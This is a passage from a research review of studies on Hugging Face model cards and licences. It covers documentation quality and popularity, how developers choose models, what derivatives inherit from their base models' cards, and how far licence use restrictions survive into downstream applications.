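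The narrower range may explain this, since a study of only the top 500 would miss most of the difference if documentation improves mainly between obscure models and well-known ones. But the 2022 data show a difference within the top 500 too. According to the journal version, 20% of the top 100 cards had all the recommended sections, compared with 10.2% of the top 500. That leaves about 31 complete cards among the other 400, or 8%.

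However, even with a gap like that, using membership of the top 100 to predict which of the 500 cards are complete gives an R² of only about 0.03, because most cards in both groups are incomplete. A regression can thus explain very little about individual cards even when the group averages clearly differ. Chae and colleagues' R² is lower still, but the two findings differ less than they seem to.

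The difference in measures probably explains more of the disagreement. Liang and colleagues counted words and sections, whereas Chae and colleagues counted terms from a risk list, some of which (such as "capability") also appear in ordinary descriptions of a model. A card could have every recommended section and few of these terms. Alibaba's Qwen models also made up 19.2% of the 500 most popular models, and their cards tend to contain few of the terms, so any link between popularity and wording will be weak.

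Data from a wider range of models support this reading. Wu and colleagues compared the most-downloaded tenth of their 66,909 models with the least-downloaded 80% and found that the popular models' cards had a median of 451 words, compared with 234 for the others. The two groups still overlap a lot, and a random card from the popular group is longer than a random card from the other about 65% of the time. Card length was the most informative of the features Wu and colleagues used to predict popularity, and removing the top 1% of models by downloads hardly changed the results.

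*What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) supports the same conclusion. According to Wu and colleagues, it rated documentation from 0 to 5 and scored the 1,000 most-downloaded models higher than the 1,000 least-downloaded.

*Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) seems to contradict this, but its sample includes only one popular model, so it can't be used to show how popular models differ from the rest. Bajcsy and Keyrouz took 16 cards at even intervals along the download ranking, drew each card's headings as a tree, and saw no relation between the tree's complexity and the number of downloads. One of the models had 148,550,580 downloads, and none of the others had more than 102.

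None of these comparisons isolates the intended-use section. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues came closest in 2022, when they found at most a moderate difference between more- and less-downloaded models. Popular models' cards clearly have more code examples and links to papers and GitHub, which could attract users even without a statement about use.

The direction of cause is also unclear. A fuller card may bring in users, but a developer with many users also has more reason to write one. The link may also arise because organisations have both more staff to write cards and better-known models. The journal version reports that organisations' accounts follow Hugging Face's recommendations for cards much more closely than individuals' accounts do. Wu and colleagues say their results are not causal, so the 42 new cards are the only direct test.

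### How developers say they choose

In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people who worked with models from the Hub. They concluded that choosing and reusing a model is much like choosing an ordinary software package, though with some problems specific to machine learning. One of these problems, according to Chae and colleagues, is that models often perform differently in use than their developers claimed. People who have experienced this have reason to trust their own tests more than the card.

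More recent work describes people choosing models largely by popularity. According to *Model Hubs and Beyond*, people often struggle to find the best model for a task and fall back on download counts, likes or recency. The Hub lets users sort search results by downloads or likes, and models near the top then get more attention and more downloads. Among 1,207 models for sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral), the first 100 had over 99.99% of the downloads.

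The researchers tested the 500 most-downloaded of these models on tweets, product reviews and financial news. The correlation between a model's popularity and its performance was at most 0.27 when they used the models as published. After they fine-tuned the models on the test tasks, the correlation was negative for some kinds of text and weakly positive for others. Download counts are therefore a poor guide even to general quality.

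Download counts are a worse guide to whether a model suits a particular job. One of the paper's examples of an overrated model is `german-sentiment-bert`, which ranked 12th by downloads but 266th on the easier tweets. The model is for German, and the tweets are in English. Its low score probably reflects an unsuitable use more than a bad model, and a reader could have predicted it from the intended language, but not from the download rank.

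Declared limits may have played little part in these choices because about 96% of the 500 cards had no information on bias, risks and limitations. The researchers found that well-documented models tended to be more popular, but as with the larger studies, this doesn't show that users chose them for their documentation.

The number of candidates is another obstacle. *HugSelect* (2026) proposes a tool for comparing models on several criteria because the Hub has become too large to search easily by hand. Someone with hundreds of candidates will probably shorten the list by task, size and popularity before opening any cards. An out-of-scope statement can then only rule out models on the shortlist, not help anyone find a better one that the first filter removed. Some people never open the card, as one developer told Tang and colleagues about the users of his own models.

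### What users ask about

The discussion pages attached to models are less direct evidence of what readers want to know. In *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer collected discussions up to January 2024 and found 11,278 that contained questions. They read a random sample of 372 by hand, found 419 questions, and tried to match each one to the part of the 2019 model card format that should contain the answer. They could match 178 (42.5%).

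| Subject | Questions | Share of all 419 |
|---|---|---|
| How to load and use the model | 82 | 20% |
| Errors and bugs | 41 | 10% |
| Intended use | 38 | 9% |
| Future versions | 36 | 9% |
| Training details | 28 | 7% |
| Licence | 21 | 5% |
| Hardware needed | 19 | 5% |

Few of the 38 questions seem to be about the uses the developers had in mind. Toma and colleagues put 28 under primary intended uses and report that these were mostly technical, such as whether a user could adapt the output to their own application. They put the other ten under out-of-scope uses. In seven of these, people asked how a model differed from others, and in three they wanted help choosing one. These ten fit the 2019 format's advice to recommend more suitable models, and they suggest that model cards could be improved by adding sentences such as "for short texts, use our smaller model instead."

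The researchers also checked whether the card already answered each question. It did for 22, though sometimes only in the model's tags or on the base model's card. Those users had either not read the card or not found the answer. If all 22 were among the 178 questions that belong on a card, the cards lacked answers to the other 156, and missing information was a much more common reason for asking than careless reading.

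We can't estimate from these numbers what share of users read cards, because people who find an answer in a card have no need to ask, and those who learn from it that a model is unsuitable can leave without commenting. The sample also misses people who misuse a model without noticing a problem, whom an out-of-scope statement is most meant to help.

Asking the developer is also an unreliable substitute for a written section. About 31% of the 11,278 discussions had no reply, and a question that got no reply within a day was unlikely ever to get one.

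People commenting on language models show even less interest in declared uses. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted 662 threads about 38 models into 58 topics, and a thread could count under several. Half the threads were about general language models and half about models that also handle images or other media. The most common topic was permission to download a model (85 threads), followed by running a model from code (61), deploying it (60) and the quality of its output (53). Only five threads concerned licence terms, and two concerned bias or fairness.

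None of the 58 topics is intended use. The closest is documentation, with 43 threads, which covers requests for guidance and basic facts about a model and may include some questions about suitable uses. Liu and colleagues also sampled only models with at least 50 threads, and users of less-discussed models, such as a small medical classifier, might ask different questions.

Many of the threads about permission concern Meta's Llama models, which users must apply for before downloading. The application step is one of the few points where a developer can put conditions in front of every user. The complaints Liu and colleagues describe are about unexplained refusals and long waits, not about what the conditions allow. One applicant for a Llama 4 model was still waiting after three days.

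### Experiments on what people do with disclosures

Several experiments have tested whether information about an AI system changes which one people choose. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 participants could use a large language model or a smaller, more efficient one. Showing them the models' energy use multiplied the odds of choosing the smaller model by more than 12. For example, if 20% of people would have chosen it anyway, that would raise the share to about 75%. A short disclosure can therefore have a large effect when people see it as they choose.

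*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the question of whether a system suits a task. Participants made judgements, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and could delegate each one to any of ten AI systems, some of them poor. One group saw no information about the systems, and another saw their accuracy. A third group, in a market with many poor systems, also saw a data-quality score representing how well each system would generalise.

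People who saw the accuracy scores were good at avoiding the poor systems, though less so when most systems were poor. They handed over no more decisions than people without the scores, but they chose better systems for the decisions they handed over. The group with both scores also avoided the poor systems, but handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They therefore did about 20% worse than if they had handed over every decision. Readers can evidently understand a disclosure and still not make the best use of it.

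An intended-use statement is harder to use than either kind of label. Higher accuracy and lower energy use are better for everyone, so a reader only has to compare two numbers. With a statement such as "not for fully automated moderation", readers must check it against their own plan and may have to give up a model they otherwise like. The statement is also usually some way down a long page, whereas participants in these experiments saw the information where they made the choice.

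Studies of cards themselves leave the same gap. Rao and colleagues' tests of RiskRAG changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of a statement about use. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), researchers gave analysts a language model's card, asked them to say aloud what they wanted to know, and then showed them an interactive version. This is a good way to learn what readers look for, but it can't show how often people open a card unprompted.

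Chae and colleagues consider a broader objection, that compulsory disclosures such as nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform people. They reply that readers of model cards are more technical than ordinary consumers. Such readers may understand the cards better, but a skilled developer in a hurry can still skip a paragraph. Chae and colleagues also suggest making users acknowledge safety information before a download. Everyone would then see it, though people could click through without reading, and software that downloads models automatically would need another arrangement.

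They call for controlled experiments on the behaviour of downstream developers, and a basic one would not be difficult. Researchers could ask participants to choose between two text classifiers for sorting short customer messages. For one classifier, half the participants would see a card that rules out texts under 100 tokens, and the other half would see the same card without that sentence. The difference in how many chose that classifier would measure the effect of the warning. If the warning had no effect, the researchers could repeat the test with the sentence at the top of the page to find out whether readers had ignored it or never reached it.

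## What fine-tuned models carry over from the base model's card

A fine-tuned model's card on Hugging Face includes the base model's statement of intended use only if the person publishing the new model adds it. On average, a derivative's card is about half as long as its base model's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards with wording typical of automatic generation. No published study seems to have compared the intended-use text of base models with that of their derivatives, so it is unclear how often derivatives keep it.

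### What the link does

The `base_model` field links the new card to the base model, but nothing in Hugging Face's documentation suggests that it copies any text. Fine-tuning tools can fill in the field without adding anything about intended use. Thinking Machines, which runs the fine-tuning service Tinker, offers a function that writes a card from settings the developer supplies, which in its example are the base model, datasets, tags, licence and language. Developers who want to describe intended uses can write their own README file, which the tool leaves unchanged.

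The person who writes a fine-tuned model's card usually did not write the base model's card. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*, Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025) used data from July 2024 to trace 53,151 chains of models from original base to final derivative. In 43,507 of them (82%), the owner of the final model owned no other model in the chain. The person deciding what to carry over therefore often has only the base model's card and any linked papers to work from.

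### Shorter cards and generated text

The largest study of these links is *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, in which Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg examined the metadata of 1.86 million models and the text of every available card. They used the metadata tag that identifies a model's base model to link each "parent" to its "children" and build family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, contains 147 models in five generations. IBM's model has 18 children, 13 of them quantized versions and five fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes have children of their own.

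Almost every model in a family tree has a card, even if it is only a few characters long, compared with 67% of models on the whole Hub. But the parent's card is on average about 5,000 characters longer than the child's, and roughly twice as long, which implies averages of about 10,000 characters for parents and 5,000 for children. Both are far above the median of 2,073 characters for all cards, probably in part because a few enormous cards pull the averages up.

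The comparison also gives more weight to well-known models. A base model with 30,000 children appears in 30,000 parent-child pairs, so an average over pairs mostly reflects how a few well-known models' cards compare with those of their descendants. The average is a poor guide to what carries over when someone fine-tunes an obscure model.

To detect automation, Laufer and colleagues searched derivatives' cards for the phrases "automatically generated" and "generated automatically", which they found in about 30% of the cards. The phrases appeared in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not merges or quantized versions, so the researchers suspect that fine-tuning libraries insert them.

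This count could be too high or too low. The Trainer's hidden comment contains one of the phrases, so a completed card is still counted if the developer forgets to delete the comment. The count also misses cards that other tools generate without either phrase. In yloa's *lora_model_4*, for example, the text below the header lists only the developer's name, the licence and the base model, followed by an advertisement for the training software. The true share of generated cards is therefore probably above 30%.

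### Why siblings resemble each other

Laufer and colleagues also measured how similar related models are. For their main results, they turned each model's metadata into a list of numbers, one for each term, with less weight on terms that many models share. They then calculated the cosine similarity of two lists *u* and *v*:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The result is 1 if both models use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they have no terms in common. On average, two fine-tunes of the same base model ("siblings") were more similar to each other than either was to the base. The general pattern was the same with other measures, including three that compared the text of the cards.

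This would be surprising if developers changed things at random. Suppose a base model has ten equally weighted terms and each fine-tune replaces three of them, leaving a similarity of 0.7 with the base. If the replacements are random and all different, two siblings share 4.9 terms on average (10 × 0.7 × 0.7), a similarity of 0.49. If both developers make the same three replacements, the siblings have a similarity of 1, while each still has only 0.7 with the base. The data look more like the second case, so developers must be making many of the same changes.

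Shared tools are one likely reason. Two cards, smokxy's *Model Card for medgemma-4b-it-sft-lora-prescription-extraction* and janetsw's *Model Card for fitz*, describe models derived from Google's medical model MedGemma. Both developers used TRL, a Hugging Face training library, and both cards contain the same sentence naming the base model and the same code example. The example's prompt is a question about whether the model would rather travel to the past or the future in a time machine, which is unrelated to extracting prescriptions. The question also appears in Ruiyang77's *Model Card for output*, which describes a model based on a later version of MedGemma, so the text evidently comes from TRL and not from the base model's card.

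Siblings also share a tag naming their common base, which the base itself doesn't have. Unless the researchers removed it, this tag alone would make siblings' metadata more alike. Another possible reason is that fine-tuners want similar things. Laufer and colleagues found that base models tend to support many languages, while their derivatives list only a few and increasingly just English. The researchers didn't measure how much each cause contributes.

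Two generated cards for sibling models can be almost identical because both omit the base model's intended-use statement, so a strong resemblance between siblings, whatever its cause, doesn't show that they kept the statement.

### When the link is missing

A derivative's card doesn't need to repeat the base model's intended-use statement if readers can find the original. In *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked how often the link to the declared base model would lead readers to the right place. They randomly sampled 378 models from the most-downloaded tenth of text-generation models on the Hub in June 2025, and two researchers compared the declared base models with developers' websites, code repositories and other documentation.

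The declared base was correct for 172 of the 177 models that had one (97.2%). The other 201 models had no declared base, but 79 of them were derivatives. In total, 172 of the 251 derivatives (68.5%) had a correct link. For almost a third of these popular derivatives, including Google's own gemma-2b-it, readers could not use the header to find the base model's card.

Some developers forget to fill in the field. Others have made a change that fits none of the Hub's four categories, such as converting a model to another file format. One such conversion of a Qwen model had the label "fine-tune", which would wrongly suggest that someone had trained it further.

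Stalnaker and colleagues found similar gaps a year earlier. Only 117,245 of 760,460 models (15.4%) declared a base model, compared with 540,838 of 1,817,398 (29.8%) in Chen and colleagues' data. The share may have nearly doubled because more models are derivatives or because more tools fill in the field, but neither study separates the two. Even among the 187 models that Stalnaker and colleagues studied most closely, all in the top 100 by downloads or likes, none of the eight quantized versions declared a base model.

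They also found 2,501 base-model declarations that they couldn't match to any model, and 675 models that declared themselves as their own base. In 16,477 cases the developer gave a model's name without its owner. Someone who writes only "roberta-base" probably means Facebook's model, but 39 others had the same name. The unmatched declarations make up only about 2% of the links in the study, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that missing links are a much bigger problem than wrong ones.

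A correct link can also stop working. Chen and colleagues took 17 weekly snapshots of the Hub from March to July 2025. Developers deleted an average of 127 base models a week, which left 528 derivatives untraceable. At that rate, deletions would affect about 5% of the derivatives in the study within a year. This is a reason to copy at least the exclusions into the fine-tuned model's card, since readers can't find them there if the card only refers to a base model page that has disappeared.

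The header may also omit a model's influences entirely. Chae and colleagues describe a "hidden heritage" problem in which developers often train a model on another model's output, or on its judgements of which answers are better, without disclosing this in any standard way. The new model may then pick up the other model's refusal behavior even though it isn't a fine-tune of it. Stalnaker and colleagues found 1,416 cases of developers listing a model as a training dataset. These were probably a mix of mistakes and attempts to record this kind of influence.

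Finally, the base model's card may contain no information about intended use, so a link to it would not help users find out what the model is for. In the 2024 data, one of OpenAI's CLIP models, which match images with text, had more than 5.8 million downloads, but its card was almost empty, with only basic training settings and software versions.

### An illustration from two model families

A fine-tuned model's card can repeat, link to, omit, extend or contradict the base model's intended-use statement. The cards below illustrate most of these outcomes, but they are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common each one is.

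The first family descends from FLUX.1 dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs. Chen and colleagues counted 32,173 models made directly from it, the second-highest number on the Hub. The developers state in the *FLUX.1 dev* card that the model is "not intended or able to provide factual information". Their out-of-scope list begins "The model and its derivatives may not be used", and its first item is any use that breaks the law. They clearly meant the list to apply to these derivatives too, but they can't make anyone display it.

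Black Forest Labs has published its own variant, described in *FLUX.1 Krea dev*. Another team used Intel's software to make a quantized version, which also has a card.

The second family descends from MedGemma and supplies the adapters. In Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, the company describes MedGemma as a collection of models trained on medical text and images, which developers can use to build healthcare applications. Besides smokxy's prescription model, its derivatives include akmaier's *Figure-captioning LoRA adapters (MedGemma-4B)*, which write captions for medical figures, and Tser-vak's *MDG 4b clinical summary*, which turns conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. (LoRA is a common method of training adapters.)

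| Derivative | Kind | What its card contains about use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Krea dev | Variant from the same company | The base model's four limitations, word for word, and an out-of-scope section | Repeated |
| FLUX.1 dev in a compressed format | Quantized version | A reworded warning against relying on the output for facts, and test scores before and after compression | Partly repeated, and extended |
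| akmaier | Adapter | A reference to Google's terms, and a limit to research and evaluation, "not for clinical use" | Linked and extended |
| Tser-vak | Adapter | A new task, a "Uses" section, and advice to review the base model's licence | Linked and extended |
| smokxy | Adapter, judging by its name | The base model's name, but nothing about use | Silent |
| yloa | Fine-tune | The name of a compressed copy of MedGemma, but nothing about use | Silent |

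None of these cards clearly contradicts the base model's intended-use statement. However, yloa lists the licence as Apache 2.0, while Google applies its own terms to MedGemma.

The card that repeats the limits word for word comes from the company that wrote the original, which knew what the limits meant and had the text at hand. The quantized version's card is arguably more useful to someone choosing between the two files, because it reports nearly identical test scores before and after compression (1.013 and 1.021 on one measure of image quality). This is some evidence that the smaller file will do the same job.

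The two adapters with new statements have the same base model, but one author rules out clinical use and the other built a model to write clinical notes. Both statements could be right because the adapters do different things, and neither author could have got the necessary wording by copying Google's card.

The cards that omit intended use leave the most work to the reader. A company that makes pharmacy software might find smokxy's model because its name suggests the task the company needs. The company can't tell from the card whether the model can read handwriting, or whether smokxy meant it for real prescriptions. The company could look at Google's card, but Google can't have tested an adapter that someone else trained later. A reader of yloa's card would have to go through the compressed copy to reach Google's.

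### What a derivative's card should keep

The 5,000 lost characters may not include the intended-use statement. They could just as well be benchmark results, code examples or details of how the original developers trained the model, much of which a fine-tuner has no reason to repeat. A short card may still lead readers to the original statement. Generated text can help here, because TRL names the base model in the first sentence, whereas many authors leave the link out.

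Many fine-tuned models need a different intended-use statement from their base model's. Laufer and colleagues found that parent and child models had different tasks in 23% of pairs. For example, a model that fills in missing words may have a child that sorts texts into categories, so the parent's description of direct use would be wrong for the child. The 23% figure probably underestimates how often the statement needs to change, because a general chatbot and a version fine-tuned to write recipes both count as "text generation", though their intended uses differ.

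Limits on safe use may also need to change. Chen and colleagues tested 105 pairs of popular base models and derivatives for three risks: making things up, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and following instructions planted in their input. Adapters and similar light fine-tuning left these risks roughly unchanged, while standard supervised fine-tuning increased them. Heavily compressed models tended to make things up more often and resist jailbreaks less, especially at only two bits per weight. Merged models tended to have risk levels close to those of one of their base models rather than the average.

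These results are a rough guide at best, because the 105 pairs are spread over several methods and three risks. They suggest that an exclusion in the base model's statement, such as "not for clinical use," is usually safe to keep until someone has evidence against it. They also suggest that anyone who fully fine-tunes or heavily compresses a model has good reason to repeat the tests behind a recommendation before keeping it.

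Laufer and colleagues have published most of the data needed for a direct comparison. Their dataset contains the cards and the links between models, but they compared the text of whole cards, not separate sections. Researchers could extract the passages about use from both cards in each pair and sort the results into the five outcomes, counting fine-tunes, adapters, quantized versions and merges separately. They would have to leave out pairs in which the base model's card has no such passage, so that they don't count these as failures to carry text over.

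They would also need to limit how often each base model appears. In Chen and colleagues' data, the ten largest families contain about 31% of all linked models, so a simple random sample of pairs would mostly measure what people do with a few cards like FLUX.1 dev's. Someone would also have to read many of the pairs. Software can find exact copies, but a reader needs some knowledge of both models to tell whether a new sentence narrows the old limit, contradicts it or correctly replaces it.

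## Whether use restrictions survive in licences and policies downstream

When a model's licence forbids certain uses, applications built on the model rarely keep that licence. In two large studies of code on GitHub, applications kept the licence label in 0.4% and 4.2% of cases. Licences change much less often between a base model and its derivatives, but the largest study of those changes doesn't report how many of them removed a use restriction. A missing label is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because the application may do nothing that the licence forbids.

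### Why researchers trace licences

Someone has to read both the original model's card and the downstream model's card to learn whether a statement of intended use has survived. Licences are easier to trace because developers record them in the card's header as identifiers, such as `apache-2.0`, which software can compare across hundreds of thousands of models. Scanners can also recognise licences in the files of GitHub projects, which usually have no model card.

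Licences are imperfect evidence of whether use restrictions survive downstream, because developers often put restrictions only in the model card, as Hugging Face did for SmolVLM. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) gives other examples, including Microsoft's language model Phi-2. Phi-2's card puts production use without evaluation out of scope, but its MIT licence contains no such limit. If an application kept the MIT licence, researchers comparing licences would count Phi-2's terms as having survived, even if the application's developer had never seen the warning in the card.

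Licence restrictions are also less specific than a good intended-use section. Developers tend to reuse standard lists, and Klyman notes that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face had adopted the Llama 2 licence. A standard list can forbid fraud and harassment, but it can't cover the limits of a particular model, such as a speech recogniser that fails on telephone recordings. Other common conditions apply regardless of purpose. Copyleft and share-alike licences, for example, require people who pass on a modified work to release it under the same or compatible terms.

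Many models have no licence label. In February 2023, only 50,506 of 159,132 models (32%) declared a licence, and 91% of those licences were permissive, according to *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2024). *Datasets, bias, licenses, and terms of use* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to changes over time. Popular models are labelled more often. In January 2026, 85% of the top 500 had an explicit licence.

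### Permissive licences and separate policies

Chae and colleagues found that 307 of those 500 models (61.4%) had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 (223) or MIT (63). They also found that 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable use policy. For 89 of these, the policy was part of a custom licence, such as Meta's for Llama. The other 17 were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy.

By these counts, none of the models with a permissive licence referred to a usage policy. Their developers may still object to some uses. Alibaba, for example, objects to high-risk uses in its Qwen policy, which its model cards don't mention.

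Even a developer who finds such a policy may be free to ignore it. Apache 2.0 lists the conditions for redistribution, such as keeping certain notices, and Chae and colleagues read that list as complete. If Alibaba releases a model under Apache 2.0 and then publishes a web page restricting high-risk uses, it is trying to take back part of the permission it already gave. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence often overrides the policy.

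Developers can't add a ban on particular uses to an ordinary open-source licence. The Open Source Initiative, which approves these licences, doesn't allow them to discriminate against any field of activity, so a licence that ruled out medical use would not qualify as open source.

A usage policy could still bind users as a contract, but they would normally have to agree to it. According to Chae and colleagues, US courts have generally been sceptical of linked terms that users had no real notice of. A company that downloaded a Qwen model from Hugging Face without visiting Alibaba's policy page could plausibly argue that it had accepted only the Apache licence.

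Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence that attaches the usage policy and puts the model card in place of the copyright notice. The ordinary licence requires people to keep notices when they redistribute a work, so this change would apparently require them to pass on the card as well. An intended-use statement would then have some legal protection against removal, at least among people who follow the licence.

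### From base model to derivative

The model family trees in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* include 320,065 parent-child links where both licences are known. The licence changed in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000.

The researchers put the most common licences in the order that best fitted the data, and 84% of the licence changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Google's Gemma licence comes first, followed by two versions of the Llama licence, with MIT and Apache 2.0 further down. The Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and its forbidden uses include sexual chatbots. Developers who replaced this licence on a derivative most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain neither condition.

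The 84% figure may include changes that added restrictions. Some licences with extra conditions come after Apache 2.0 in the order, including OpenRAIL, the copyleft licence GPL 3.0 and a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Replacing Apache 2.0 with one of these adds conditions but still fits the order. Loosening seems to be common, especially for models with a company's own licence, but the paper gives no rate for it.

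The share of use restrictions that survived could be well below 85%, because that average also counts permissive licences, which have none to lose. Permissive licences make up over 60% of those that developers report on the Hub. In the extreme case where 60% of the parents had permissive licences and every change happened among the other 40%, more than a third of the links from parents with stricter licences would have changed.

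The researchers suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action, but carelessness would explain the data equally well. Some unchanged licences may not reflect a decision either, because Hugging Face's Trainer copies the base model's licence into a new card unless the developer supplies a different one.

### From model to application

The losses are much larger when programmers put a model into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured them in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, starting with 9,112 models that had more than 20 likes. They searched GitHub for Python files containing each model's full name, such as `microsoft/codebert-base`, then analysed the code's structure to check that it loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 6,999 models in 136,375 code repositories. They identified the licences in each repository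 with a program called ScanCode and compared them with the model's licence using a table of compatibility rules.

The study found a licence conflict in 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application (35.5%). In at least 97% of the conflicts, the application had a permissive licence and the model had a stricter one. Behavioural-use licences account for 109,214 of the conflicts (85%), so the conflicts mainly concern restrictions on use.

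Two years earlier, Pepe and colleagues had looked for similar conflicts in 17,365 GitHub projects and found 707. All involved either GPL 3.0 or a Creative Commons share-alike licence, neither of which forbids any particular use. The researchers seem to have counted most OpenRAIL licences as permissive. According to a count cited in *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), 9.81% of the models on Hugging Face had an OpenRAIL licence at the end of January 2023. At that rate, about 15,600 of the models Pepe and colleagues studied would have had one, but they classed fewer than 5,000 as having anything other than a permissive licence. The rise from 707 to 128,568 therefore doesn't measure how much worse the problem has become.

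The measured rate of conflict depends heavily on the rules used to detect it. Jewitt and colleagues found a rate of 35.5% with their own rules, 3.2% with the table behind the European Commission's licensing tool, and 1.1% with a table from an earlier study of models and software. They argue that the two tables miss most conflicts because they were not designed for behavioural-use licences. Such licences commonly require an application to include the model's original terms even if its own code has a different licence, such as MIT, and the researchers' rules reflect this.

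Hardly any downstream developers seem to include use restrictions. For each type of model licence, the table below compares how often applications of those models had the same type with how common that type was among all the applications' licence labels.

| Type of licence on the model | Applications with the same type | Share of all labels in applications |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% | 90.6% |
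| Copyleft | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Share-alike | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Behavioural-use | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The last column estimates roughly how often each type of licence would survive if programmers ignored the model's licence. Permissive licences survive at almost exactly that rate, so their survival doesn't show that programmers paid attention to the model's terms. Copyleft and non-commercial licences appear several times more often than that, which suggests that some programmers follow them or choose models whose terms match their own. Behavioural-use licences account for only 995 of 513,561 labels. Most of these programmers probably gave their code their usual licence without thinking about the model's, rather than deciding to remove a restriction.

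ScanCode may have missed some behavioural-use licences, and Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the labels would carry over into their results. But the scanner would have had to miss almost all of these licences to change the overall finding.

### Tracing whole chains

The same team then followed licences from datasets through models to applications in *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026). Each chain links a dataset, a model whose header names that dataset as training data, and a GitHub application that loads the model. The researchers sorted 270 licence names into groups, such as permissive and copyleft, and removed chains with a licence name they couldn't classify. This left 232,270 chains containing 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications.

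In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the dataset, model and application had no clear licence, so the researchers measured how licences changed in the other 87,639 chains. Behavioural-use licences survived 55.8% of the steps from dataset to model but only 4.2% of the steps from model to application, where permissive licences replaced them in 77.9% of cases.

Copyleft licences had the opposite pattern, surviving only 0.9% of the steps from dataset to model but 39.0% of those from model to application. Jewitt and colleagues point out that programmers have known copyleft for decades and have tools that check for it, whereas no such tools exist for lists of forbidden uses. That explanation is plausible, but coincidence probably raises the 39.0% figure too. Many programmers choose the GPL for their own reasons, and the study counts this as survival if the model also has a copyleft licence. Such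 coincidences are less likely with licences written for AI models, because few programmers would choose one unless they were using an AI model.

Restrictions can also disappear before a model is published. The owners of the wukong100m dataset forbid commercial use and derivatives. The study found 89 models with it listed as training data, and none has a licence with similar restrictions.

The 4.2% is about ten times the 0.4% from the earlier study, partly because the two studies count different things. The earlier study counted links between models and applications. The later one counted chains from a dataset through a model to an application, so a model with many training datasets produces many chains for each application. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model for comparing sentences, has 21 named training datasets and is used in 1,656 applications. It could account for up to 34,776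 chains, or 15% of the total. Restrictions rarely survived in either study, but neither gives a reliable rate for a typical application.

The chains also come from an unusual part of the Hub. Only 7.1% of models name their training data in the header, and the researchers sampled from the most popular models and datasets. They are unsure which way this affects the results. Developers who name their data may also be more careful about licences, in which case restrictions survive even less often elsewhere. But a search of public code misses companies' private products, where lawyers may insist on keeping the model's terms.

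Some of the "applications" in such searches are software libraries rather than products. Pepe and colleagues found modified copies of Hugging Face's Transformers library, which names many models in its code, and one copy counted as a project that used 463 models.

### What happened to StarCoder's restrictions

StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a behavioural-use licence from BigCode, an international research group. Jewitt and colleagues found 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a recognised licence. The behavioural-use label was missing from 314 of them.

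Suppose one of these applications is a code-completion tool for a text editor, an ordinary use of StarCoder, and its programmer releases it under the MIT licence. A second programmer turns the tool into a bot that posts answers on forums without anyone checking them. Klyman lists BigCode among the developers that prohibit automated posting. But the second programmer sees only the MIT licence, which allows any use, and has no reason to look for other restrictions.

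Jewitt and colleagues go too far in saying that "no record of those prohibitions survives" for the 314 applications, because a record remains on the model's own page. An application that loads StarCoder by name usually fetches the model from Hugging Face when someone runs it. Gorwa and Veale show that people had to accept BigCode's terms and share their contact details there before they could download the model. With that requirement in place, the second programmer would have had to accept the terms at least once, but people who use the finished bot through a website would never see them.

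### Why a lost label doesn't prove a breach

It is debatable whether an application has to carry the licence of a model it only downloads. Pepe and colleagues argue that such an application is still a derivative work, so a conflict between the licences is a possible violation, though they add that interpretations vary between jurisdictions. One could object that the programmer has copied only the model's name, and that whoever runs the code gets the model and its licence from the original page. Chae and colleagues note that derivatives are much harder to define for models than for programs. If the objection is right, many of the 128,568 conflicts are not violations.

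A model or dataset can keep its licence label without meeting the licence's terms. Jewitt and colleagues cite an earlier audit of theirs in which more than 96% of the models and datasets with a permissive label lacked the full licence text that the licence requires.

The labels also don't show what an application does, so all 314 StarCoder applications without the label could be harmless, and one of the seven with it could be doing something the licence forbids.

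When an application doesn't pass on a model's licence terms, its users lose a warning that could have prevented an honest mistake. For example, the application ai-gradio uses SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a language model whose licence forbids commercial use. The application has no licence, so a company that builds on it would learn of the restriction only by looking up the model.

Many of these gaps would be easy to close. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that suggests compatible licences, and it found at least one for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. For the rest, the programmer might have to use a different model. Jewitt and colleagues also want Hugging Face and GitHub to display the licences of a project's models and datasets next to its own and to warn users when these conflict.

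### Who can enforce a restriction

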